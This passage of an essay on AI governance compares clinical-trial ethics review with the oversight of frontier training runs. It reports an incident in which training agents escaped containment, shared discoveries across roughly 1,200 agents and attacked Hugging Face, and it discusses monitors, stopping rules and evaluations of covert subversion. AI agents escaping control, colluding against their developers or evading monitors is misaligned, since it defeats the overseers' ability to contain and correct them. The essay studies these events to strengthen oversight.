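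The decision to restart is harder to assess. According to Constellation Research, OpenAI said in August that before restarting it would run smaller training jobs and tests, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. Ten days later, on 28 August, it restarted its largest run, according to Not For Private Gain. The escape followed in September, and the guidelines on safety documents came out a month after the restart. Nobody has shown that the restart caused the escape, but OpenAI resumed the run before it had published, and perhaps before it had agreed on, the rules for continuing such a run.

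The Preparedness Framework should have supplied those rules. OpenAI had said it would add safeguards for models at the critical level before any model reached it, but Astra reached that level for cyber operations before the framework was updated. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising safeguards it should have prepared. In August, OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards, revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. That is better than continuing as before, but managers had to choose the conditions for a restart while an expensive run was waiting. Stopping rules are meant to spare people that choice, so they should also set the conditions for restarting.

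As with ethics boards, the public record doesn't show any harm that private objections prevented. If an objection leads a team to improve its isolation before a run starts, OpenAI has no incident to announce.

### Which failures would a doctor recognise?

Most of these failures have a precedent in medicine, though the fit is seldom complete.

| Failure | Closest medical precedent | What is different |
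|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-4 in India | None among the four trials that hurt people, all of which had approval | The test began before the reviewers had seen it |
| Dispute over GPT-4 Turbo | Boards that disagreed about which studies needed full review | An executive, not the board's staff, reportedly said that no review was needed |
| GPT-4o update | French reviewers whose outdated form left out key questions about risk | Some testers noticed the problem anyway |
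| Attack on Hugging Face | A volunteer's cough at Johns Hopkins, and the first sick volunteer in Rennes | The agents helped one another across separate tests |
| Slow stop on 20 September | The Rennes protocol, which did not require anyone to withhold the next dose | The agent could act much faster than the people deciding |

Rennes is the closest match. In both cases, people had a serious warning and the next step went ahead by default. Both need a clear stopping rule, and once the work stops, it must not resume until a person gives a reason to continue.

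The Hopkins case also resembles the late-May sighting in that the people overseeing the work had not seen a warning that others had, so it would be unfair to call either case a failure of their judgement.

Medicine has no equivalent of the agents' cooperation. Patients in a trial might compare symptoms in a waiting room, but they do not work together to escape the hospital's control. By Not For Private Gain's count, about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out and they all work separately, an average of one would escape. But there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a way out, and if it can tell the others, all 1,000 may escape. A safety document that estimates the risk from one agent and multiplies it by the number of agents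 would therefore badly understate the danger.

Training runs and drug trials can both move too fast for a warning to help, though training runs move faster. In the London trial, the solution was to wait between doses. A training run takes so many actions that a person cannot review each one before the next begins, so an automatic stop has to provide some of the protection that a pause between patients provides in medicine.

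### Most of the evidence comes from the companies

After a suspicious death, French inspectors could question the staff of the drug company and the ethics committee and publish what they found. For the Hugging Face attack, information about the dates, alerts and reasons for each decision comes mainly from OpenAI. Platformer noted that American law did not require the company to publish so much detail. OpenAI therefore deserves more credit for its openness, but it also chose what the public would see.

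Outside researchers investigated part of what happened. For Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, focusing on how the agents behaved. OpenAI removed some material from their report, but the researchers did not think the missing information was important to their conclusions, apart from the omissions they marked in the text.

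The limits of the investigators' assignment matter more than the redactions. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the restart and the attack, but not the late-May sighting or the decision of 27 June. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and Redwood Research explains that checking the report's claims was outside their task. So there is an independent account of what the agents did, but the account of why people let them continue still comes largely from OpenAI. The company has since promised outside evaluators regular access inside the company.

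Former employees are another source, though they have interests of their own. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. He blames the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, the September guidelines will achieve less than intended, because a rushed team can fill in a safety document with as little care as a launch report.

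A few days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its programme on safety cases, and another, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and the third researcher, Balesni, deny leaking to the press and say they worked with outsiders within the norms of the time. They fear that colleagues who no longer know where the limits are will stop raising concerns.

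Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the messages and policies at issue are not public, and the company may have had good grounds for the dismissals. But the guidelines depend on employees being willing to write a blunt dissent report, veto a run that their colleagues want or tell a senior leader that an alert is serious. If the remaining staff believe, rightly or wrongly, that the three lost their jobs for speaking too freely, some will write milder reports.

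## Which features of review have improved safety decisions?

Medicine has tried many ways of improving review, and an AI company could copy most of them, but hardly anyone has measured whether they prevent harm. The best evidence would be a controlled comparison of similar groups with and without a feature. A before-and-after study is weaker because other things may have changed at the same time. Many reforms rest only on an inquiry's recommendation or somebody's informed opinion. An inquiry can show how a precaution would have worked in the disaster it examined, but not how often it would help elsewhere or how much it would burden trials that would have gone well anyway.

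### Sorting by risk

Britain sends studies with "no material ethical issues" to a small sub-committee, which works by email or online. This frees full committees to spend more time on harder cases, such as trials of dangerous drugs. In 2025 these sub-committees handled 1,191 studies, 30% of the total, in a median of 20 days, according to the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review*. The agency's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* gives a median of 28 or 29 days for ordinary review, so the fast track saves applicants little more than a week.

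Applicants use the questions in the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate review toolkit* to decide whether their study qualifies for fast-track review. Most of the early questions are about facts, such as whether the study includes prisoners, tests a drug or exposes anyone to extra radiation. A single "yes" sends the study to a full committee. Some later questions need judgment, such as whether an interview covers "highly sensitive topics". Staff then check the answers, because applicants can misjudge which review their study needs. When the agency announced the toolkit, many fast-track applications did not qualify and were delayed by having to move to full review.

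Britain's drug regulator has a different kind of fast track, based on precedent. One condition in *Inclusion and exclusion criteria for automatic authorisation* is that the regulator must have approved a trial of the same drug within the past two years, at the same dose or a higher one and for at least as long, so that an old approval never covers a larger risk. An AI company could apply the same principle by fast-tracking a run only if its reviewers had recently approved one with an equally capable model, the same tools and at least as much network access. The company's largest runs would almost never qualify, because they are meant to produce a more capable model.

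All these figures measure speed, so they don't show whether fast-tracked studies harm more people than they would have after full review, or whether committees make better decisions with the time they save. Fontanesi and colleagues came closer to testing a sorting method at the San Diego campus. They built an algorithm from old applications and tried it on 3,828 newer ones, where it identified 93% of those that were later delayed in committee. It wasn't built to predict danger, and a company that wanted an algorithm to do that would have few serious incidents to train it on.

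Sorting also requires a check on the fast-tracked studies, since they may get no other close review. Suppose a company's staff classify 200 experiments as routine and are wrong about four. If an auditor re-examines 20 of the 200 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the four is 35%. Re-examining 100 raises that chance to 94%. A small audit can reveal that sorting is generally careless, but it will usually miss a handful of dangerous mistakes.

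### Specialists for unusual hazards

The ethics committee that reviewed the London trial of TGN1412 in 2006 knew it needed an immunologist. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) records that three immunologists responded to the committee's request, but only one dealt directly with the design of the trial. That response, written on the drug company's headed paper, described the risk of a dangerous immune reaction as low. The committee approved the trial without questioning the plan to dose eight people within two hours.

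The regulator's medical assessor did not question the timing either. Official advice at the time was that ethics committees could generally rely on the regulator to judge a drug trial's safety. So the committee could assume that the regulator had checked the design, and an expert had apparently looked at it too. The committee needed an expert independent of the company, with a specific instruction to challenge the dosing plan.

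Gordon Duff's inquiry recommended a standing group of independent experts to help the regulator with high-risk drugs, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006). Britain still has one. The current official guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, lists the circumstances that may call for expert advice. Several of them have a close parallel in AI:

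| Warning sign in a drug trial | Possible equivalent in a training run |
|---|---|
| The drug sets off a cascade that the body may not be able to control | Agents can pass a discovery to one another |
| Animal tests are unlikely to predict the effect on people | Small models are unlikely to show what the large one will do |
| The active substance has a new kind of structure | The company is using a new training method |
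| Similar products have caused serious concern in other trials | Another developer's model has escaped in a similar environment |

An applicant whose drug needs this advice must write a separate document for the experts that justifies, among other things, the starting dose, the time between dosing one participant and the next, the size of the dose increases and the choice of hospital. The document can't just refer to other parts of the application. This requirement might have helped in London, where nobody had to justify the dosing timetable.

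Expert advice can add 90 days to the regulator's decision, for a maximum of 120 days, but few applicants face that wait. The expert group considered 15 papers in 2025, five at meetings and ten in writing, according to the Commission on Human Medicines' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some of those papers may not have concerned dangerous trials, because the group also advises on vaccines and other biological medicines.

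The evidence for the panel is that an inquiry recommended it. Disasters like the London trial were already rare, so even a long period without another would not show that the panel had prevented one. Still, the case for specialists is fairly strong because their absence visibly affected the questions people asked. An AI company would need professional penetration testers to examine its containment, but it may struggle to find independent specialists in an unreleased model.

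### One volunteer first

Duff's inquiry wanted one person to receive a new high-risk drug first. The Royal Statistical Society wanted researchers to justify, in every first trial in people, how long the other participants should wait. It also wanted protocols to state how long laboratory results would take. A pause is little use if the next dose is given before the results of the last one arrive, as happened in Rennes.

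Dosing one person first works best against reactions that are common and fast. In London, all six men who received the drug fell ill, so the first man's reaction would have given a warning. If a drug harms one person in ten, dosing one volunteer first will reveal the harm only 10% of the time, and dosing six people one by one will reveal it only 47% of the time. In Rennes, the first volunteer fell ill on the fifth day of dosing, so starting that person a day ahead of the others would not have protected them.

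A company can stage a training run in a similar way, for example by starting with a few agents, few tools and a short run, and expanding only after people have read the logs. But a very small first stage can miss rare problems. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, at least one would escape 63% of the time, while a trial with ten of them would see an escape only about 1% of the time.

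Results from the small first stage also become less informative as training continues, because the model keeps changing, so the company needs to repeat that stage whenever the model, its tools or its tasks change substantially. For drugs, the evidence for staging is an inquiry's recommendation backed by simple arithmetic, and nobody has tested staging in a controlled comparison.

### What 3,000 quiet episodes prove

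Staging raises the question of how long a quiet period has to last before it is reassuring. Suppose monitors watch 3,000 training episodes, each of them one attempt at a task, and see no serious incident. If the true chance of an incident in each episode is p, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record happen only 5% of the time:

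(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3,000, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or about 1 in 1,000. If the full run has a million episodes, it could therefore still contain about

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 incidents.

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 clean episodes can't establish that. To bring the limit down to one expected incident per million, the monitors would have to watch three million episodes without seeing an incident.

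The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and representative of the rest of the run, and that the monitor misses nothing. Training can break all three assumptions.

The 3,000 episodes might consist of 100 tasks with 30 attempts at each. If a model's misbehaviour depends entirely on the task, the company learns no more from 30 attempts than from one. It then has only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 3%, or 30,000 incidents in a million episodes. Independence also fails when agents share what they learn, because one agent's discovery makes the next agent's escape more likely.

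The early episodes are also unrepresentative because they come from a less capable model. Later tasks may be harder, and a model that is stuck may try things it never needed to try before. No simple correction exists, because the early data contain no information about abilities the model did not yet have.

A monitor that misses incidents is easier to correct for, provided someone knows what share it misses. If it catches half, the upper limit on the incident rate doubles to about 2 in 1,000, or 2,000 incidents in the full run. But a detection rate measured on examples the staff planted themselves may be too high.

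A clean record is useful mainly for ruling out frequent problems. If one incident could be catastrophic, the company can't rely on incidents being rare. It has to make sure a misbehaving agent can do little damage before something stops it.

### Watching the totals

Someone also has to review the evidence as it comes in. In large drug trials, this is often the job of an independent data monitoring committee, which sees the results for each treatment while the doctors and patients still don't know who is getting which one. The committee can recommend stopping the trial.

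In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, as in the invented trial of 2,000 heart patients, the danger was visible only in the totals. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The trial compared several of these drugs with a placebo. In 1989 its monitoring board saw that more patients were dying on two of the drugs than on placebo, and the trial stopped giving them. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

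This is better evidence than exists for most features of review, because the board's decision ended a real and otherwise hidden harm, but it is still a single case. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of trials with and without such a committee, and doing so would be hard to justify now.

Checking trial data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a committee checks a harmless drug five times and treats any result at the usual 5% level as alarming, it has about a 14% chance of a false alarm over the whole trial. Trial designers therefore set stricter thresholds in advance, especially for the early checks. The monitors on a training run may check thousands of times a day, so if a company didn't correct for this, there would be so many false alarms that staff would soon ignore them.

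The Royal Statistical Society recommended that protocols for first trials include an estimate of how many adverse reactions to expect at each dose. It would help if a training team likewise wrote down, before the run, how many blocked attempts to reach the internet it expects. Suppose it expects two in the first 100,000 episodes and the monitors record nine. If the estimate was right and the attempts were independent, chance would produce nine or more less than once in 4,000 runs. Something is wrong with either the model or the team's understanding of it, and the team should stop the run until someone finds out which.

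One successful connection to the internet is enough to show, without statistics, that containment has failed, so OpenAI's automatic stop suits that kind of event. A monitoring group is more useful for patterns that can't be seen in any single alert, such as a slow rise in attempts across several jobs. The group needs totals from every team to see these patterns. In July 2026, one part of OpenAI knew about the agents' messages while the people handling the incident did not.

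### Letting reviewers talk to applicants

Much of the delay in ethics review comes from exchanging letters about small problems. The Medical College of Wisconsin tried having researchers attend the review meeting. When board members find a mistake, someone from the research team corrects it on a computer in the room, and the board can approve the study at the same meeting. Turnaround fell from 70.6 days to 20, according to Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%*. Pearce appears to cite the same project, with slightly different figures.

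Some of the improvement in this comparison probably came from choosing experienced applicants and giving them early meetings, rather than from the new process itself. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment* describes a plan to admit only teams that had volunteered and had recently had at least three protocols approved at their first meeting. The college also aimed to meet these teams within 14 to 20 days of their applying. Under its 2026 eligibility rules, a study must also be a priority for its department, and other offices must finish their checks by a deadline before the meeting.

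The process measured speed rather than safety, but one example shows how a conversation between researchers and the board could improve a decision. Researchers planned to hide which treatment each patient was getting by covering the drip bags. A pharmacist on the board pointed out that the drug came in a bottle, so the plan wouldn't work. The researchers and the board agreed on a solution in the meeting. A reviewer with practical knowledge could have raised the same point in a letter, but the answer would have taken another week or two.

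Conversation would be especially useful for reviewing a training run because the reviewers can ask for a demonstration. If the safety case depends on a network block, they can ask the engineer to try to get through it while they watch. However, a confident engineer may win the reviewers over, and it is harder to refuse someone in person. The evidence for real-time review is a before-and-after comparison with a selected group, and it supports only the claim about speed.

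### Withholding the money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers the harm to society that ethics boards normally leave out. Researchers who apply for a grant from an AI research funding programme must describe their project's risks to society and how they will address them. Academics from several fields then comment, and the programme does not release the money until the review is complete. The programme makes the final funding decision.

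In *ESR* (2021), Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe the first year of the review process they designed and ran. The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. In a survey of the lead researchers on the small projects, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Among those the panel had asked to respond, 67% said so.

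That result is encouraging for a new process, but it does not measure reduced harm. Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects did not answer the survey. If the review influenced none of those projects, the share would be about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues also note that they had no record of the researchers' earlier attitudes, and that some people applied to the programme because it included the review. These people might have thought about the risks anyway.

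Even if the 58% figure is accurate, it doesn't show that review made projects safer, because a changed design may be no safer than the original. Researchers from 15 projects gave interviews, and only four could name concrete changes. One said the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy, and another had changed how it worked with local experts. Finding out whether such changes reduced harm would require following the projects for years and comparing them with similar projects that had no review. Any harm from other people's use of the research would be even harder to trace. In the survey, 73% thought the review made public criticism less likely, but a project that avoids criticism can still cause harm.

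By 2024 the process had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that runs the grants. In its submission to the US National Science Foundation, the institute reports that bias came up as a risk in 80% of its projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, but it doesn't report how many harms were prevented.

The panel's comments are better evidence of its value than the survey is. For 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised an issue that the researchers had not mentioned, although nobody checked how important those issues were.

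Two details of the design would also work well at an AI company. At first, researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers changed the form to ask what applicants would do about each risk, which is harder to answer with reassurance. The panel's first comments were anonymous, to protect relations between colleagues. Reviewers inside a company may need the same protection when they criticise a run that a friend has worked on for months.

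The greatest strength of ethics review is that researchers can't skip it and still get funding. For a training run, the equivalent of funding would be access to chips. If the software that assigns chips to jobs won't start a large run without a record of approval, a manager can't start the run and get it reviewed later. The software would have to count small jobs together, since they could add up to a large run.

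### Scales, precedents and shared test cases

To make risk labels less vague, the Royal Statistical Society recommended that the company and the regulator independently rate each planned dose of a new drug as low, medium or high risk. A high rating would rule out healthy volunteers. The Society also wanted companies and regulators to describe risks with numbers more often than with words.

This scheme is useful because the rating has a fixed consequence, so a reviewer cannot call a trial high-risk and then approve it for healthy volunteers. Two independent ratings also reveal disagreement before anyone has to defend a position. A company could do the same for containment, with separate levels for a model that has no network connection, one that can reach internal services and one that can reach the internet. For now, the evidence for such scales is expert recommendation. A numerical rating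 can also look more certain than it is, especially when nobody has seen a similar model.

A file of past decisions could make reviewers more consistent. Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues (2014), in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, mention researchers' complaints that nobody compiles boards' rulings, so each new board invents many of its own rules. To be useful, a file has to record the reasons for each decision. A record that reviewers approved web access in March is a dangerous precedent if the March model could barely use a browser. If the record adds that they approved it because the model failed every basic hacking test, later reviewers can tell when the precedent stops applying. The evidence for this feature is little more than opinion, and the largest training runs have few close precedents.

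Shared test cases can show whether reviewers need help. In Britain's Shared Ethical Debate exercises, several ethics committees review the same application and then compare their conclusions. They can learn from one another without affecting a real study. The exercises reveal inconsistency between committees, but not a hazard that every committee overlooks.

GAO's undercover test of three American boards solved that problem by planting a known flaw. Several AI companies could do the same by giving their review panels an identical invented safety case, for example one in which the monitor cannot read messages between agents. If three of five panels miss the flaw, the companies will have found a weakness in review that years of real approvals might not have revealed. The test is inexpensive, puts nobody at risk and reveals no secrets about a real model. It measures the quality of review, but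 improves it only if the panels change what they do afterwards.

### Finding out what happened

Reviewers can't improve their judgment of risk unless they learn how their decisions turned out. The Thai committees that Adams and colleagues studied tracked what they called outcomes, such as approval rates, the ethical issues members raised and researchers' comments. But a board could do well on all of these even if the studies it approved injured people.

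The Royal Statistical Society wanted drug regulators to pool data on serious reactions in first trials. Its working party had resorted to freedom of information requests to try to find out how risky such trials were. The Society proposed annual reports covering trial designs as well as the reactions, so that readers could calculate rates. Ten serious reactions in 50 trials would suggest a much higher risk than ten in 5,000. Duff's inquiry also suggested that regulators share safety information from early trials, including those that had gone badly, through a database that would be confidential at first.

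AI companies could gain a lot from pooling their records because each has so few large runs. If five companies each had 3,000 episodes without an incident, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the incident rate of 1 in 5,000 for the combined data, instead of 1 in 1,000 for each company alone. But this works only if their models and environments are similar enough to count as one group, and they may not be. Descriptions of how things went wrong are probably more useful than pooled rates, because a company that learns how another's agents escaped can check for the same vulnerability before its next run.

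Companies have reasons not to report incidents, since a report can embarrass them, help a rival or reveal weaknesses to an attacker. A confidential database would reduce these problems if the companies trusted whoever ran it. Both inquiries recommended shared records, but neither could show how many injuries these would prevent.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

People who have worked towards the same goal for months are poor at noticing why it might fail, so some organisations appoint a critic. OpenAI's dissent report is an example. Psychologists have studied appointed critics in controlled experiments, but most other features of review have not been studied this way.

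Experiments on appointing a devil's advocate have had mixed results. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. But in experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking in a group than an appointed devil's advocate did, even when the group knew that the advocate personally agreed with the assigned position.

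One explanation is that people treat a role-player's objections as part of an exercise. They answer the objections, feel they have considered the other side, and become more confident in what they already thought. A sincere dissenter is harder to dismiss because they will still disagree afterwards.

These were short laboratory tasks, and the participants had little at stake. The 2001 experiments measured the ideas people produced, not whether they made safer decisions. Unlike a participant in a laboratory debate, the writer of a dissent report has time to look for evidence, and the team must answer in writing. A critic who finds an open network connection is useful whether or not they sincerely oppose the run.

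The experiments suggest that an appointed critic is better than none, but a company should choose someone who has real doubts. It could ask everyone who knows the run to state their largest worry privately, then appoint the person with the most serious one. That person would need time to investigate and some assurance that a blunt report would not harm their career. If nobody admits to doubts about a frontier run, the company should ask whether its staff feel free to express them.

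### Ranking the features

The table ranks the features by how strong the evidence is that they improve safety decisions, so studies of speed count for little. Monitoring committees come first because they have stopped real harm, even though the experiments on dissent had better controls. The ranking is a judgment, and the differences in the lower half are small.

| Feature | Best evidence | Fit to a training run |
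|---|---|---|
| Monitoring committees and stopping rules | A heart trial in which comparing totals revealed extra deaths | High, if the group sees data from every team |
| Dissent | Controlled experiments, but not on safety decisions | High, if the critic has real doubts and can be blunt |
| Staged exposure | Inquiry recommendation and simple arithmetic | High, but each stage expires as the model changes |
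| Test cases with planted flaws | GAO's undercover test, which exposed one careless board | High, and cheap to repeat |
| Specialist panels | Inquiry recommendation | Medium, because few independent people know the model |
| Shared incident records | Inquiry recommendations | Medium, because companies want secrecy |
| Withholding resources until review is complete | Survey of researchers at Stanford | High, because companies control access to chips |
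| Direct talk with applicants | Before-and-after study of speed | High, because engineers can demonstrate their safeguards |
| Sorting by risk | Routine statistics on speed | High, because nobody could fully review every small job |
| Risk scales | Expert recommendation | Medium, because nobody can measure a new model's risk precisely |
| Precedent files | Opinion | Low for the largest runs, which have few close precedents |

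## Should the reviewers sit inside the company or outside it?

Reviewers of medical studies are either colleagues of the researchers or employees of companies that the researchers pay. Neither kind is independent in the ordinary sense, and there is more argument than evidence about how much this matters.

### Members with ties to industry

*Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (Campbell et al., 2006) reports a survey of board members at 100 American academic institutions, 574 of whom replied. In the previous year, 36% of them had at least one relationship with industry, such as consulting. Such a relationship isn't in itself a conflict of interest, since someone who advises a maker of hip implants can review a sleep study fairly. But 78 members, about 15%, said their board had reviewed a protocol from a company they had ties to or from one of its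 competitors. Of those 78, 23% never told a board official about the tie, and about a fifth always voted on such protocols.

At least some of these members seem to have broken the rule against reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest. The survey can't show whether they approved worse studies as a result. About 86% of members thought a colleague's ties had never improperly affected a decision, though people may not notice such an effect in a colleague they like.

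Excluding everyone with ties would rule out many of the people who know a type of drug best, because they have often worked for its makers. The London trial's ethics committee ran into this problem when it looked for an immunologist.

### Boards that the applicant pays

A commercial board's conflict of interest comes from its business model. The board charges for a review whatever it decides, so it loses little money by refusing one trial, but it would lose a lot if the sponsor took its next 20 trials elsewhere. Private equity investors own the two largest companies in the market.

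A sponsor that dislikes one board's answer can also try another. In 2002 the FDA considered making applicants tell each new board about earlier reviews. It dropped the idea in 2006, having concluded that this kind of shopping either did not happen or was not a big enough problem to justify a rule. Without such a rule, it is hard to see how anyone would know. If each board independently has an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous study, a sponsor who tries three boards will get an approval with probability

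1 − 0.8³ = 49%,

compared with 20% for a sponsor who has to accept the first answer.

Inspectors rarely check either kind of board. GAO reported in 2023 that the health department's oversight office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and that the FDA averaged 133. Even if they never inspected the same board twice, the two agencies would need about 17 years to inspect all 2,300. GAO recommended that both agencies assess, based on risk, whether they were inspecting enough boards.

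Nobody seems to have shown that commercial boards make worse decisions than university boards. In GAO's undercover test, one commercial board approved the invented device, but two other commercial boards rejected it. None of the four trials that ended in disaster had gone through an American commercial board, but that also proves little, because most boards then were not commercial. To compare the two kinds of board fairly, researchers would have to give both the same flawed protocols, and the largest commercial boards have declined even to be interviewed.

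The reasons for suspicion still hold. A commercial board also has a reason to be careful, since a disaster could ruin its business, as the undercover test helped to ruin Coast. But that incentive is weak when the dangers rarely come to light.

### Four meanings of "independent"

Arguments about independence often run together four separate questions:

- Who pays the reviewers?
- Who decides what evidence they see?
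- Can they stop the experiment?
- Can they publish what they find?

A reviewer can have strong powers or good evidence and still get money from the companies it reviews. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plan to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. The FDA has the strongest power of any reviewer to stop a trial, but fees from drug companies pay for more than half of its drug review. A data monitoring committee has better evidence than anyone else in a trial, but it usually only recommends stopping, and the sponsor often pays its members.

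The main options for reviewing an AI training run differ on all four questions.

| Option | Who pays | Evidence | Power to stop a run | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal panel with vetoes | Company | Potentially everything | Yes | Company decides |
| Internal audit | Company | Potentially everything | No, but it can alert the directors | Company decides |
| Company ethics board | Usually the company | Mostly what managers provide | Only if its decisions are binding | Depends on its charter |
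| Embedded evaluators | Company, donors or both | What the contract allows | No | Yes, within the contract's limits |
| Government body able to block training | Taxpayers or industry fees | What the law lets it demand | Yes | Depends on the law |

### Reviewers inside the company

An internal panel, like the senior leaders who can veto a run at OpenAI, has the best chance of seeing everything and acting on it quickly. Its members also have the most to lose from a refusal, since they may hold shares in the company and some may have spent months preparing the run. If a panel has never used its veto, nobody outside can tell whether every run it reviewed was safe or it was unwilling to refuse one.

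Internal audit is a partial remedy. An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board of directors, so bad news doesn't have to go through the managers being checked. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out that directors often work part-time and rely on management for information. They think directors therefore need an independent ally in the company, and that internal audit could fill that role.

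The panel judges whether the run is safe enough, while an auditor would check whether the alerts reached anyone, whether the monitors were switched on and whether the last shutdown drill took place. An auditor with access to every team might have caught the missing monitoring and the unshared warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack. But auditors can concentrate too much on paperwork, as the railway inspector complained after Ladbroke Grove. An AI auditor would need to open the logs and test the controls, which takes skills that few accountants have.

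A company can instead set up an ethics board, a group of advisers who may come from outside. Schuett and colleagues list six jobs for such a board, from advising the directors to protecting whistleblowers, and suggest it could act as an institutional review board with a wider remit than protecting human subjects. Such boards have a poor record. Google closed its external advisory council one week after announcing it, amid protests about some of the members. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the 11 ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them.

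The Axon members had no power to stop the plan, so their strongest option was to leave, which they could do only once. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. But complying with a decision about a post costs Meta very little compared with halting a frontier run, so its willingness to accept the board's rulings is weak evidence that it would accept an order to halt a run.

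Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly themselves if they rely on the board's work. Any additional reviewer could have this effect, and it may have happened between the ethics committee and the regulator in the London trial.

There is a little evidence about how internal boards work in practice. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 technical staff from companies, universities, government bodies and nonprofits. It concludes that boards that review algorithms were among the more effective internal measures, and that an IRB alone was not enough. Support from leaders and a place in the organisation's existing approval process mattered most to success, and financial pressure was the biggest obstacle. These are the impressions of 17 people,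 and most of the algorithms they worked on were far less dangerous than a frontier model. Still, if financial pressure is already the main obstacle for a hospital's software, it will be a larger one for a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips.

### OpenAI invites four groups inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to unreleased models and internal records. Embedded evaluators can test a model during development, whereas outside groups used to test it mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that late stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model,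 and nobody can test those by querying the finished product.

In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Later that month, the company published its priorities for such work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wanted assessors to examine whether training methods reward deception, review safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release, and check whether teams had kept to the conditions in those cases. Very few ethics boards check this thoroughly what happens after they approve a study.

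On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce study the behaviour and risks of AI models, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model.

| Group | Main question | Access | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
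| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, records of training episodes and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests and safety cases | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about its training? | Model internals | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

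METR's assignment comes closest to reviewing a training run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities, within agreed limits, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Apollo has a broader assignment and planned to send six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

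Six people working for four months put in about 500 working days, far more than the six days researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices after the July attack. Goodfire's role looks more like a supplier's than an auditor's. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

### Who pays and who may publish

Some evaluators refuse payment from the companies they assess but accept other support. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment for the six-week project, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and office space. METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. OpenAI previously offered every outside assessor payment that did not depend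 on the results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

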